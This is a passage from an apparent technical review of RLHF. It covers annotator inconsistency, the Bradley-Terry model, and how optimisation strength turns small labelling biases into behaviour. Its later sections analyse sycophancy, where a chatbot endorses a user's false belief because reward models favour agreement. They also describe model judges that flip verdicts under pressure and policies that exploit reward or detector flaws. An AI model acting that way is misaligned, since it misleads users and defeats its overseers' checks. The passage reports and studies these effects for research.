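Jeong and colleagues also looked at why comparing answers fails on misleading pairs. They read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts, and in 64 of them the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose. They then had the judges analyse each answer before deciding. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 38% when it analysed the two answers side by side, and 54% when it analysed each one alone before comparing them. The analyses had the same layout, so the difference probably comes from seeing both answers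 at once.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Bansal and colleagues' comparison of formats makes sense only if annotators have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, that annotators often don't. They draw on survey research about non-attitudes, the answers people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. In a 1964 study, Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave almost random answers.

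Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for annotators who had judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once on a 100-point scale. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes. In 14 others, they thought the annotator had a real but different reason each time. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive another.

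In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. Three pairs each contained the same request in different words. In 71% of cases, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Inconsistent annotators also rated requests 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random noise, removing these annotators would make the averages more precise without systematically raising or lowering them.

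The rating scale could cause part of this link, though. Someone who gives almost every dangerous request a score near 100 will look consistent because the scale leaves little room to vary. The 18.6% doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. Both datasets contain ratings, so these results can't show whether comparisons produce fewer empty answers.

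### Choices that annotators don't recognise

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when their choice is swapped. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some of the choices, a new page showed the response they had selected and asked why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected response instead. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

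One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then swapped in the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Other participants gave reasons that matched their original choice, so they may have remembered it without noticing the swap. Nine people who had reported no swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants may have noticed something but decided not to object.

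People defended answers they had rejected at about the same length and speed as answers they had chosen, so a written reason is a poor check on a label. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were wrong or random, because participants made them before the swap. In real annotation work, the correct label would already be in the dataset by that point.

Model judges had a different weakness. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted this while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. But when Wu correctly stated a model's choice and then said that the other response was much better, the median model switched 91% of the time.

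Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model, using a public dataset of about 160,000 preference pairs from Anthropic. Wu reversed a random share of the labels before training and tested the trained models on intact labels. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses also shrank. For a small model, it fell by half once about 16% of the labels were reversed, and for a larger model, once about 33% were. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss this change.

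Smaller score differences aren't necessarily harmful, because a model trained on less reliable labels should be less certain, and choosing responses depends on their order. Wu tested this by letting the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses and scoring the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels are no better than coin flips. Even at 50%, the scores that the model trained on those labels gave its own picks rose with every increase in the number of candidates. Wu reversed the labels at random, so the experiment can't show what happens when a question format pushes many labels in the same direction.

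### When the format matters less

Comparing can be easier than rating, as the contractors in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments found in some domains. But easier judgements don't always produce more agreement, though supporters of comparisons often say that annotators agree more when they compare answers than when they rate them.

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, collected ratings and comparisons from the same people for 100 pairs of chatbot responses. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For written responses, agreement was 0.23 for ratings and 0.22 for comparisons. For the same responses read aloud, it was 0.32 for ratings and 0.16 for comparisons. These results don't support the idea that comparisons are more reliable than ratings, but the test isn't clean because annotators had already rated both responses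 before comparing them.

There is better evidence that people and models agree more when a question has fewer possible answers. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, cite a study in which people and a language model judged whether search results were relevant. Their agreement was 0.4 to 0.5 on a yes-or-no question and 0.3 to 0.4 on a four-point scale, where 0 is again chance. Some of the extra agreement comes from leaving out distinctions on which the judges would have differed.

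A stronger argument for current practice is that when one answer is clearly better, people usually prefer it even if the format changes. When Bansal and colleagues' annotators judged a correct and an incorrect answer to a simple factual question, they favoured the correct one in both ratings and comparisons. Across the pairs where the two methods gave the same winner, the ratings differed by 1.58 points on average, compared with 1.28 where they gave different winners. Broukhim and colleagues found a similar pattern between text and audio. Readers and listeners preferred the same response for only 53 of the 100 pairs, about what chance would give, but they agreed more often when the researchers excluded pairs where the preference was close.

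Close calls can still matter a great deal in training. When Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 40% of the test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest differences changed only 23%, and randomizing the labels across the whole dataset changed 44%. Reversing every close call is a worst case that no question format would produce, but Bansal and colleagues' two formats did disagree most on close calls.

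## What can a reward model learn from "this one is better"?

A preference label identifies the better of two responses, but a reward model has to give each response a score. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, to learn these scores from the labels. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Chess ratings work in much the same way. They are calculated from the results of past games, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

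### Turning preferences into scores

For a prompt x and two responses A and B, the Bradley-Terry formula is:

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Here r(x, A) is the score of A as a response to x, and P(A over B) is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. The sigmoid function σ turns any difference t into a probability, and exp(−t) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power −t. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

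Nobody knows the scores in advance, so developers train a neural network to produce them. For a label with winner W and loser L, the training loss is:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, W) − r(x, L))

The loss is small when the network scores the winner well above the loser. It is 0.31 if the winner's score is higher by 1, and 1.31 if the loser's is higher by 1. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over all labels.

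Suppose 73 of 100 annotators prefer A to B. The average loss is then smallest when the reward model scores A about 1 point higher than B, because a larger gap would raise the loss on the 27 labels favoring B by more than it would lower it on the other 73. The size of the gap therefore depends on how often annotators agree, which isn't the same as how much better A is. If all 100 prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even if A is better only because it has one fewer typo.

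### Two bad answers can look like two good ones

If a reward model scores two responses at 2 and 1, it predicts that 73% of annotators will prefer the first. Scores of −8 and −9 give the same prediction because the difference is still 1. Two good explanations of a drug's side effects can therefore produce the same labels as two dangerously wrong ones, and the loss is the same whether the network scores the wrong pair at −8 and −9 or at 2 and 1.

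Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so a developer could add 10 to all of the reward model's scores for one prompt and nothing to its scores for the next without changing the loss. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude that developers should either fix the level of the scores by some convention or read them only as comparisons and rankings.

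A trained network still has to output a number, and it applies what it learned from one prompt to others. It may well give bad answers lower scores in general. But if it gives two bad answers high scores, no preference between them will correct those scores.

The overall level of a reward model's scores matters for deciding whether a single reply is good enough, but not for choosing among several replies to one prompt, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change their order. Suppose a shop's chatbot sends a reply if its score is above zero and otherwise passes the customer to a person. If the reward model scores every reply about refunds 10 points too high, the chatbot will send even a reply that invents a refund policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends a separate calibration step that converts scores into probabilities before they are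 used for safety checks or for routing requests. Calibration needs information that preferences don't contain, such as labels that mark single replies as right or wrong.

The same problem arises with abstaining. If annotators see only attempted answers to an unanswerable question, their labels rank the guesses but don't indicate whether the model should have guessed. The reward model's score for "I don't know" then depends on what it learned from other prompts.

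Developers can include abstention among the responses. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a dataset built from 100 legal questions, each with six versions of the retrieved text. When the text was not enough to answer the question, a fixed rule ranked abstaining above any attempted answer. The dataset left out pairs of attempted answers to such questions, counting them as ties, so a model can learn that abstaining is better than guessing but not which guess is worse. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) instead lets annotators reject all the responses and sets the score of that choice to zero. A score above zero then means the response is acceptable for that prompt.

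Leaving out the level also has an advantage, because annotators don't have to share a scale. A strict teacher might give two essays 4 and 3 out of 10, and a lenient one might give them 9 and 8. They disagree about both scores but would produce the same preference label.

### When no set of scores fits

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that some set of scores reproduces the true probability that people prefer one response to another. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop this assumption and start from the probabilities themselves. They prove that if such scores exist, minimising the loss recovers the probabilities for practically every pair that occurs in the data, given enough labels and a reward model flexible enough to produce the right scores.

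Pukdee and colleagues also show that suitable scores are guaranteed to exist if the winners and losers are produced independently of each other. For example, a developer might have a strong model write every winner and a weak model write every loser. Up to a constant, the score of a response is then the logarithm of how many times likelier the strong model is to write it than the weak one. An answer that both models are equally likely to write scores 0, whether it is correct or wrong. The scores measure resemblance to the strong model, which may or may not match quality. They also warn that the Bradley-Terry model may fit poorly if someone creates each winner by editing the loser, because the two are then closely related.

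Preferences can also be circular. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. This can happen when people notice tone in one pair and accuracy in another. No scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

Training still produces scores, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that the resulting predictions move toward the closest match to the annotators' preferences that any scores could produce. They measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and weight each pair by how often annotators compared it. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, A, B and C get equal scores and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If they never compare C with A, the scores fit the other two pairs perfectly, and the model predicts that 84% of people prefer A to C, when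 only 30% do. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the developer's choice of pairs.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test for such circles. The test adds up, around a loop of responses, the logarithm of the odds that people prefer each response to the next. Scores can fit the preferences exactly only if every loop adds up to zero. In the example, each step contributes ln(70/30), or about 0.85, so the total is about 2.5.

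The paper finds that labels will usually fail this test if annotators pay more attention to some pairs than to others. The fitted scores can then reverse the ranking annotators would give after careful thought. But passing the test doesn't prove that the labels are good. A consistent preference for short answers or familiar formats fits a set of scores perfectly, so a reward model can learn this systematic error without any sign of it in the loss.

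Pukdee and colleagues ran a simulation to see whether more data helps. They created two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, but only the first followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With 128 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points for the first set and 10.2 for the second. With 131,072 comparisons, the errors fell to 2.8 and 6.6 points. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so most of the remaining difference comes from the model's poor fit to the second set, which more labels can't fix.

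### Pairs that nobody compared

If the members of two chess clubs never play each other, their results can't show which club is stronger, because adding 500 points to every rating in one club would not change the prediction for any game that has taken place. A single game between the clubs would connect the two rating scales, but one lucky win could then shift the ratings of a whole club. Many games between them would connect the scales more reliably.

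If annotators compare four responses to a prompt in two pairs, A with B and C with D, the labels determine the difference within each pair but not whether A is better than C. Comparing B with C as well would link all four. If a dataset has only two responses per prompt, the labels directly constrain only one difference for each prompt, although the policy may write thousands of other responses to it.

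Neural networks can link responses that nobody compared, because responses share features. A network that learns from one prompt that people dislike insults will probably give insults low scores elsewhere. Pukdee and colleagues therefore define connectivity in terms of both the data and the network. Connectivity is low if two sets of scores can give nearly the same predictions for the compared pairs but differ a lot on the responses that matter in use.

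To test the idea on real data, they trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all the models on pairs from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. The "margin" column shows how far apart the models' scores typically were.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
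| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP gave the smallest margins but did better than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety and were poorly connected to the test pairs. UltraFeedback did best, with large margins and fairly high connectivity. But these are only four datasets, and they differ in many other ways. Connectivity also doesn't explain why PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF. The correct answers in the test came from another reward model, so the accuracy column measures agreement with that model.

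### From two options to an open choice

Even perfect predictions for pairs don't settle what people would choose from a longer list. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry formula is:

P(A from a list) = exp(r(x, A)) / the sum of exp(r(x, y)) over every response y on the list

With two responses, this is the same as the original formula. With more, it implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on which other responses are available.

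Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *RLHF and IIA* why this fails for text. Suppose a model has to guess a person's favourite pet, and half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. The answers "dog" and "cat" get equal scores, and each wins half the time. If "feline" is added as a third answer, it gets the same score as "cat" because it means the same thing, and the formula predicts that each answer will win a third of the time. But dog lovers would still choose "dog", so it would win half the time, while "cat" and "feline" would get a quarter each. This problem is common because almost any response has many paraphrases.

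The error can reverse a reward model's ranking if annotators pick a favourite from more than two responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and annotators see two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. The 60% split evenly between the two popular answers, so each is chosen 30% of the time, while the third is chosen 40% of the time. The scores that best fit these choices put the less popular kind ahead by ln(40/30), or 0.29. If annotators had compared one answer of each kind, the popular kind would have led by ln(60/40), or 0.41.

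A better base policy can make this worse, because it fills the list with more answers of the popular kind, which split the vote. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the base policy wrote the popular kind 80% of the time, but after training on choices from lists of more than two answers, the policy consistently wrote the less popular kind.

Xu and colleagues also tested real reward models on the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who wanted a short answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. It chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases, whether it was shown one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. The one trained on lists of four was right less than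 half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. The published test covers a single prompt with simulated annotators, but simple arithmetic explains the result. Three GPT-4 answers that share 70% of the votes get about 23% each, less than the 30% that go to the GPT-3.5 answer.

Xu and colleagues suggest that breaking each choice into pairs might help. In the 60:40 example, this works only if annotators rank all three answers. If they just pick a favourite and the developer counts it as beating the other two, the third answer beats each popular answer by 40 to 30 and is still wrongly ranked first. With full rankings, each popular answer beats the third by 60 to 40, because everyone in the majority puts both popular answers above it. The InstructGPT contractors ranked every response in a set, so their labels avoid this problem.

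The flaw is also mild in standard RLHF, where annotators compare two responses and the policy learns to produce high-scoring ones. Adding "feline" to the possible answers doesn't change the score of "dog". But some other methods go wrong even when annotators compare only two responses. Inclusive learning, for example, trains the policy directly so that the ratio of its probabilities for two responses matches the ratio in which people prefer them.

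Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea, 40% prefer another, and each idea can be worded in ten ways. Inclusive learning makes each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the less popular one, so the policy expresses the popular idea 60% of the time. If the less popular idea has 100 wordings instead, the popular idea's share drops to 13%, and with 1,000 wordings to 1.5%, although nobody's preferences have changed. Long answers have more wordings than short ones, so Xu and colleagues predict that such methods favour long answers. They proved the effect mathematically but did not measure it in a trained chatbot.

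Adding an option can also change the order of two others even when annotators compare only pairs and rank everything consistently. Suppose a chatbot suggests dinners to 100 people, of whom 55 rank pizza first, curry second and salad third, and 45 rank curry first, salad second and pizza third. If the only options are pizza and curry, pizza wins by 55 to 45 and gets the higher score. If salad is added and each person compares all three pairs, curry wins 145 of its 200 comparisons and pizza only 110. Because annotators compared every pair equally often, the fitted scores follow the number of wins, so curry gets the highest score.

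*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which an extra option reverses the result like this. The trained policy almost never produced one of the two original options, but produced it almost every time once a third was added. Whether this is a mistake is debatable, because although most people prefer pizza to curry, curry is nobody's last choice.

### Judging the decision or the reward

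When people compare clips, a developer also has to assume what they are judging. The method of Christiano and colleagues assumes that people prefer the clip in which the robot or player collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) question this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends before the car hits it. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The scrape reduces the reward and the first clip contains no penalty, so under the usual assumption people would prefer the first clip, though most would probably prefer the second.

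The reward collected during a clip is its partial return, R. If people judge clips by partial return, the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is:

P(1 over 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, the amount of reward that the behaviour in a clip gives up compared with the best possible behaviour. If chance plays no part, the formulas are:

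regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

P(1 over 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁)

V(start) is the most reward anyone could still collect from the start of the clip, and V(end) is the most anyone could still collect from its end. If chance plays a part, regret depends on each action's expected result, so buying a lottery ticket can be a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

For example, a robot is five steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return formula predicts that people's preferences will split 50:50. But the first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret formula therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer the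 first clip.

Knox and colleagues tested both formulas on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who had learned the rules of a delivery game and then compared short clips of it. Regret predicted the preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for coin flips. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave, so neither formula predicted individual judgements well.

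The researchers then learned rewards from the preferences and worked out the best way to play under each. Both formulas always led to nearly perfect play with about 180 or more preferences, but with 90 or fewer, the regret formula did so more often. The team had chosen some of the clips to help the partial-return formula. Without those clips, it led to worse play than moving at random.

If people judge decisions while the algorithm assumes they judge reward, the learned scores measure how good each action is in the long run. In the robot example, a step toward the goal has a regret of 0 and a step away has a regret of 2. Preferences between single steps therefore determine that a step toward the goal should score 2 points higher, but they don't determine either score. Scores of 0 and −2 fit the preferences, and so do 1.5 and −0.5.

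If a step forward scores 0 and a step back scores −2, a robot that maximizes its total score goes straight to the goal. If the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, it gains 1 point each time it steps forward and back, so it can score more by pacing forever than by finishing. The labels are the same in both cases. A robot that chose the higher-scoring step each time would reach the goal either way, but one that adds up the scores as rewards behaves differently depending on their overall level, which the labels don't determine.

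In a follow-up study, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) compared these two ways of using the scores in 1,080 simulated runs. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which way would do better by checking whether a loop like the robot's pacing had a positive total and whether the best behaviour was to finish the task. They also proved that the mistake does no harm if the best action in every situation scores 0. It can even speed up learning, because each score already accounts for later consequences. This may explain why an assumption that describes people poorly has often worked well.

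The difference between the formulas usually disappears for language models. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) test whether training people or changing the question brings their judgements closer to a chosen formula. They note that most RLHF for language models treats each reply as a single step. The policy then only needs to find the highest-scoring reply to each prompt. This is the right goal under either formula, although searching for high scores can also enlarge any errors in them.

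The difference could return if developers add up scores over a whole conversation. Suppose annotators prefer a reply that asks a clarifying question because they expect a better answer to follow. The question's score then already includes some of the value of that later answer. If scores are also high overall, a chatbot trained to maximise their total could learn to keep asking questions and never answer.

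## How does optimisation enlarge a small labelling bias?

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, which is false. The base policy agrees in 30% of its answers and corrects the user in the other 70%. When annotators compare one answer of each kind, 60% prefer the one that agrees, perhaps because it sounds friendlier. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. For simplicity, let every agreeing answer score 0.41 and every correcting answer score 0.

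### What training does to a score gap

RLHF usually raises the policy's average score while penalising it for moving away from the base policy. The standard objective is to find the policy π that maximises:

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π, π_base)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new policy from the base policy, and β sets the strength of optimisation. With a large β the penalty is small, so the policy can move far in pursuit of high scores. (Some papers use β for the weight of the penalty instead, so their large β means weak optimisation.) The policy that maximises this objective is:

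π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's base probability by exp(β r) and divides by Z(x), the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the muscle example, the multiplier is exp(0) = 1 for a correcting answer and 1.5 to the power β for an agreeing answer. At β = 1, agreement gets 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 and correction gets 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so Z(x) is 1.15 and the new policy agrees 0.45 / 1.15 = 39% of the time.

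| β | Weight of an agreeing answer | How often the policy agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 96% |

The labels recorded how many people prefer the agreeing answer when they see both, whereas the last column shows how often the chatbot tells users something false. Nobody asked the annotators how often it should do that, and their 60% doesn't determine the answer. The two numbers would match if the base policy agreed half the time and β were 1, or if it agreed 30% of the time and β were about 3.1, but the method isn't designed to make them match.

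The same arithmetic makes RLHF useful. If 60% of annotators preferred the correcting answer, agreement would fall from 30% to 5% at β = 5.

A value of β means little without the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. Real training also only approximates the formula. Still, developers use small penalties. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty weight of 0.02, which is nominally β = 50.

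### The change is a covariance

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, generalise this calculation. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief although it is false. Let g be any measurable behaviour, such as 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. They prove that, for the ideal policy above:

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(β r)) / Z

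The covariance, Cov, is positive if responses with a high g also tend to have a high weight. It is calculated over responses from the base policy, so a developer could in principle work out before training whether a behaviour will become more common. For the muscle claim at β = 5, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.59 − 1) = 1.38 and Z is 2.98. Dividing the covariance by Z gives an increase of 0.46, which takes agreement from 30% to 76%.

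The factor 0.3 × 0.7 measures how much the base policy varies between agreeing and not agreeing. If the policy never agrees with a claim, the factor is zero and no score gap can make it agree. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy that is confident of its facts is effectively safe from this mechanism. But strong optimisation can overcome a small factor. With a base rate of 1%, the same 60:40 preference would raise agreement to 7% at β = 5 and 37% at β = 10.

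When optimisation is weak, the change is roughly β times the covariance between g and the score, so its direction depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average score. When optimisation is strong, a few responses with very high scores can matter more than the average. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction reverses. For illustration, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 corrections score 0 and the remaining one scores 3. The policy starts at 30% agreement and rises to 49% at β = 1, because agreeing answers score higher on average. Agreement then falls to 39% at β = 2 and 9% at β = 3, because stronger optimisation increasingly favours the rare correction that scores 3. A rare agreeing answer with a very high score would have the opposite effect. A developer who tests only weak optimisation could therefore get the direction wrong.

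Best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, follows a similar rule:

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. In the muscle example, every agreeing answer scores above every correction, so best-of-N returns a correction only if all N candidates are corrections. The chance of agreement is 1 − 0.7^N, which is 76% for four candidates and 94% for eight. Because only the order of the scores matters here, a 51:49 preference would give the same figures as a 99:1 preference. In practice, the two groups' scores overlap, which weakens the effect of a small gap.

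### From the labels to the gap

Optimisation can enlarge a score gap only if one already exists. Shapira and colleagues trace the initial gap to mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the error. For each mixed pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response, and they average this over pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits and labels are unlimited, the result equals the gap between the average scores of the agreeing and correcting responses. For the muscle claim, this gap is ln 1.5.

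The measure averages log-odds, so it can give a different result from a simple count of wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons but have a slightly lower average score than corrections, so very weak optimisation would reduce agreement. But at β = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 37%, because the policy has mostly dropped the absurd answers and kept the ones that usually win.

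When preferences are circular or otherwise don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the bias guarantees a gap in the same direction only if it is large compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the labels favour agreement by 0.32 on average, but the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07.

If annotators favour whichever side the user is on, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, even when the dataset is balanced between the two sides of a dispute. Labels that favour agreeing with users who fear vaccines don't cancel out labels that favour agreeing with users who trust them, because both reward agreement.

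Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are by taking factual questions and adding either a user's mistaken guess ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, language models wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. The answers written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, though the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

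The researchers then applied best-of-N to a different model's responses. Sycophancy increased with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and decreased on the others. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses, so this result mainly confirms that a gap measured on one model's answers also appears in another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

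These experiments use reward models that were already trained, so they don't show that biased labels caused the gaps. A reward model might score a false answer highly because it lacks the relevant information. The instructions could also have changed the answers' style, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. All three reward models are small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

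### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They look for the policy closest to the one RLHF would produce, among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does. The answer is to subtract a fixed amount λ from the score of every agreeing response to such a prompt:

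λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if this is negative

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average weights, exp(β r), of agreeing and correcting responses. In the muscle example, λ is ln 1.5 at every β, which cancels the gap and returns agreement to 30%. The penalty doesn't change the relative odds of any two corrections after RLHF, so a clear correction keeps its advantage over a muddled one.

The chatbot would still agree with the false claim 30% of the time, because the penalty only prevents an increase. A developer also needs to know which user beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, even when a response only accepts the premise of a question. If the detector makes mistakes, the policy can learn to exploit them. Calculating λ for every prompt is impractical at scale, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single λ for all prompts, which guarantees only that agreement with false claims does not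 increase on average. They did not test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

A penalty on one habit may also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues tested this with a length penalty. As they increased it, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence. This is probably because hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly. Sycophancy did not change significantly. The experiment used one small model and did not include an agreement penalty, so the size of any similar side effect from an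 agreement penalty is unknown.

### Why an accurate reward model can train a bad policy

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on labelled pairs, meaning how often it scores the preferred response higher. This test can't reveal a bias that the test labels share. On the muscle claim, 60% of labels favour the agreeing answer, so a reward model achieves the highest possible accuracy on mixed pairs, 60%, by always scoring agreement higher.

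Even with perfect test labels, accuracy mostly measures performance on typical responses, while optimisation selects the highest-scoring ones. Suppose one in 1,000 of the base policy's responses is terrible, and the reward model gives these the top score but ranks everything else perfectly. A random pair contains one of these 0.2% of the time, so the reward model's accuracy is 99.8%. Best-of-10 returns a terrible response 1% of the time, best-of-100 10% of the time, and best-of-1,000 63% of the time.

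Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove a general version. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as under the base policy, so errors on rare responses can matter up to N times as much. Their upper bound on the lost win rate, where win rate is the share of comparisons a policy wins against the base policy, grows roughly in proportion to N times the pairwise error. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N comes close to the best win rate that any method of sampling and scoring can guarantee. Picking at random from the top-scoring tenth of a large sample avoids the growth with N, and in the example above would return a terrible response only 1% of the time.

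But a good win rate can hide serious harm. A response that tells a patient to take ten times the right dose counts as one lost comparison, just like a response with a clumsy sentence. Sriraman and Block show that a low pairwise error does not guarantee a high average true reward. Lamparth and colleagues cite a related proof by Fluri and colleagues, first circulated in 2024, that limiting a reward model's average error does not in general guarantee low regret, which is the true reward a policy loses because it was optimised for the wrong scores.

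A reward model's accuracy can also fall during policy training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions instead of text. The reward model was accurate on the policy's actions at first but quickly became less accurate as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model with more weight on the kinds of action the current policy takes brought the policy close to the best possible result in three rounds.

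In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the regret of a language model optimised with it. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true standard and used it to judge policies optimised with the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and the policy's result, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies with quite different regret.

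The best test pairs depended on how hard the method optimised. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted results best when the test compared middling responses with poor ones. For PPO, which pushed the policy further, the best test compared top responses with middling ones. This fits the idea that strong optimisation depends on how the reward model judges unusually good responses. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from drawing the test responses from the model they were about to optimise, perhaps because its responses before training are still typical.

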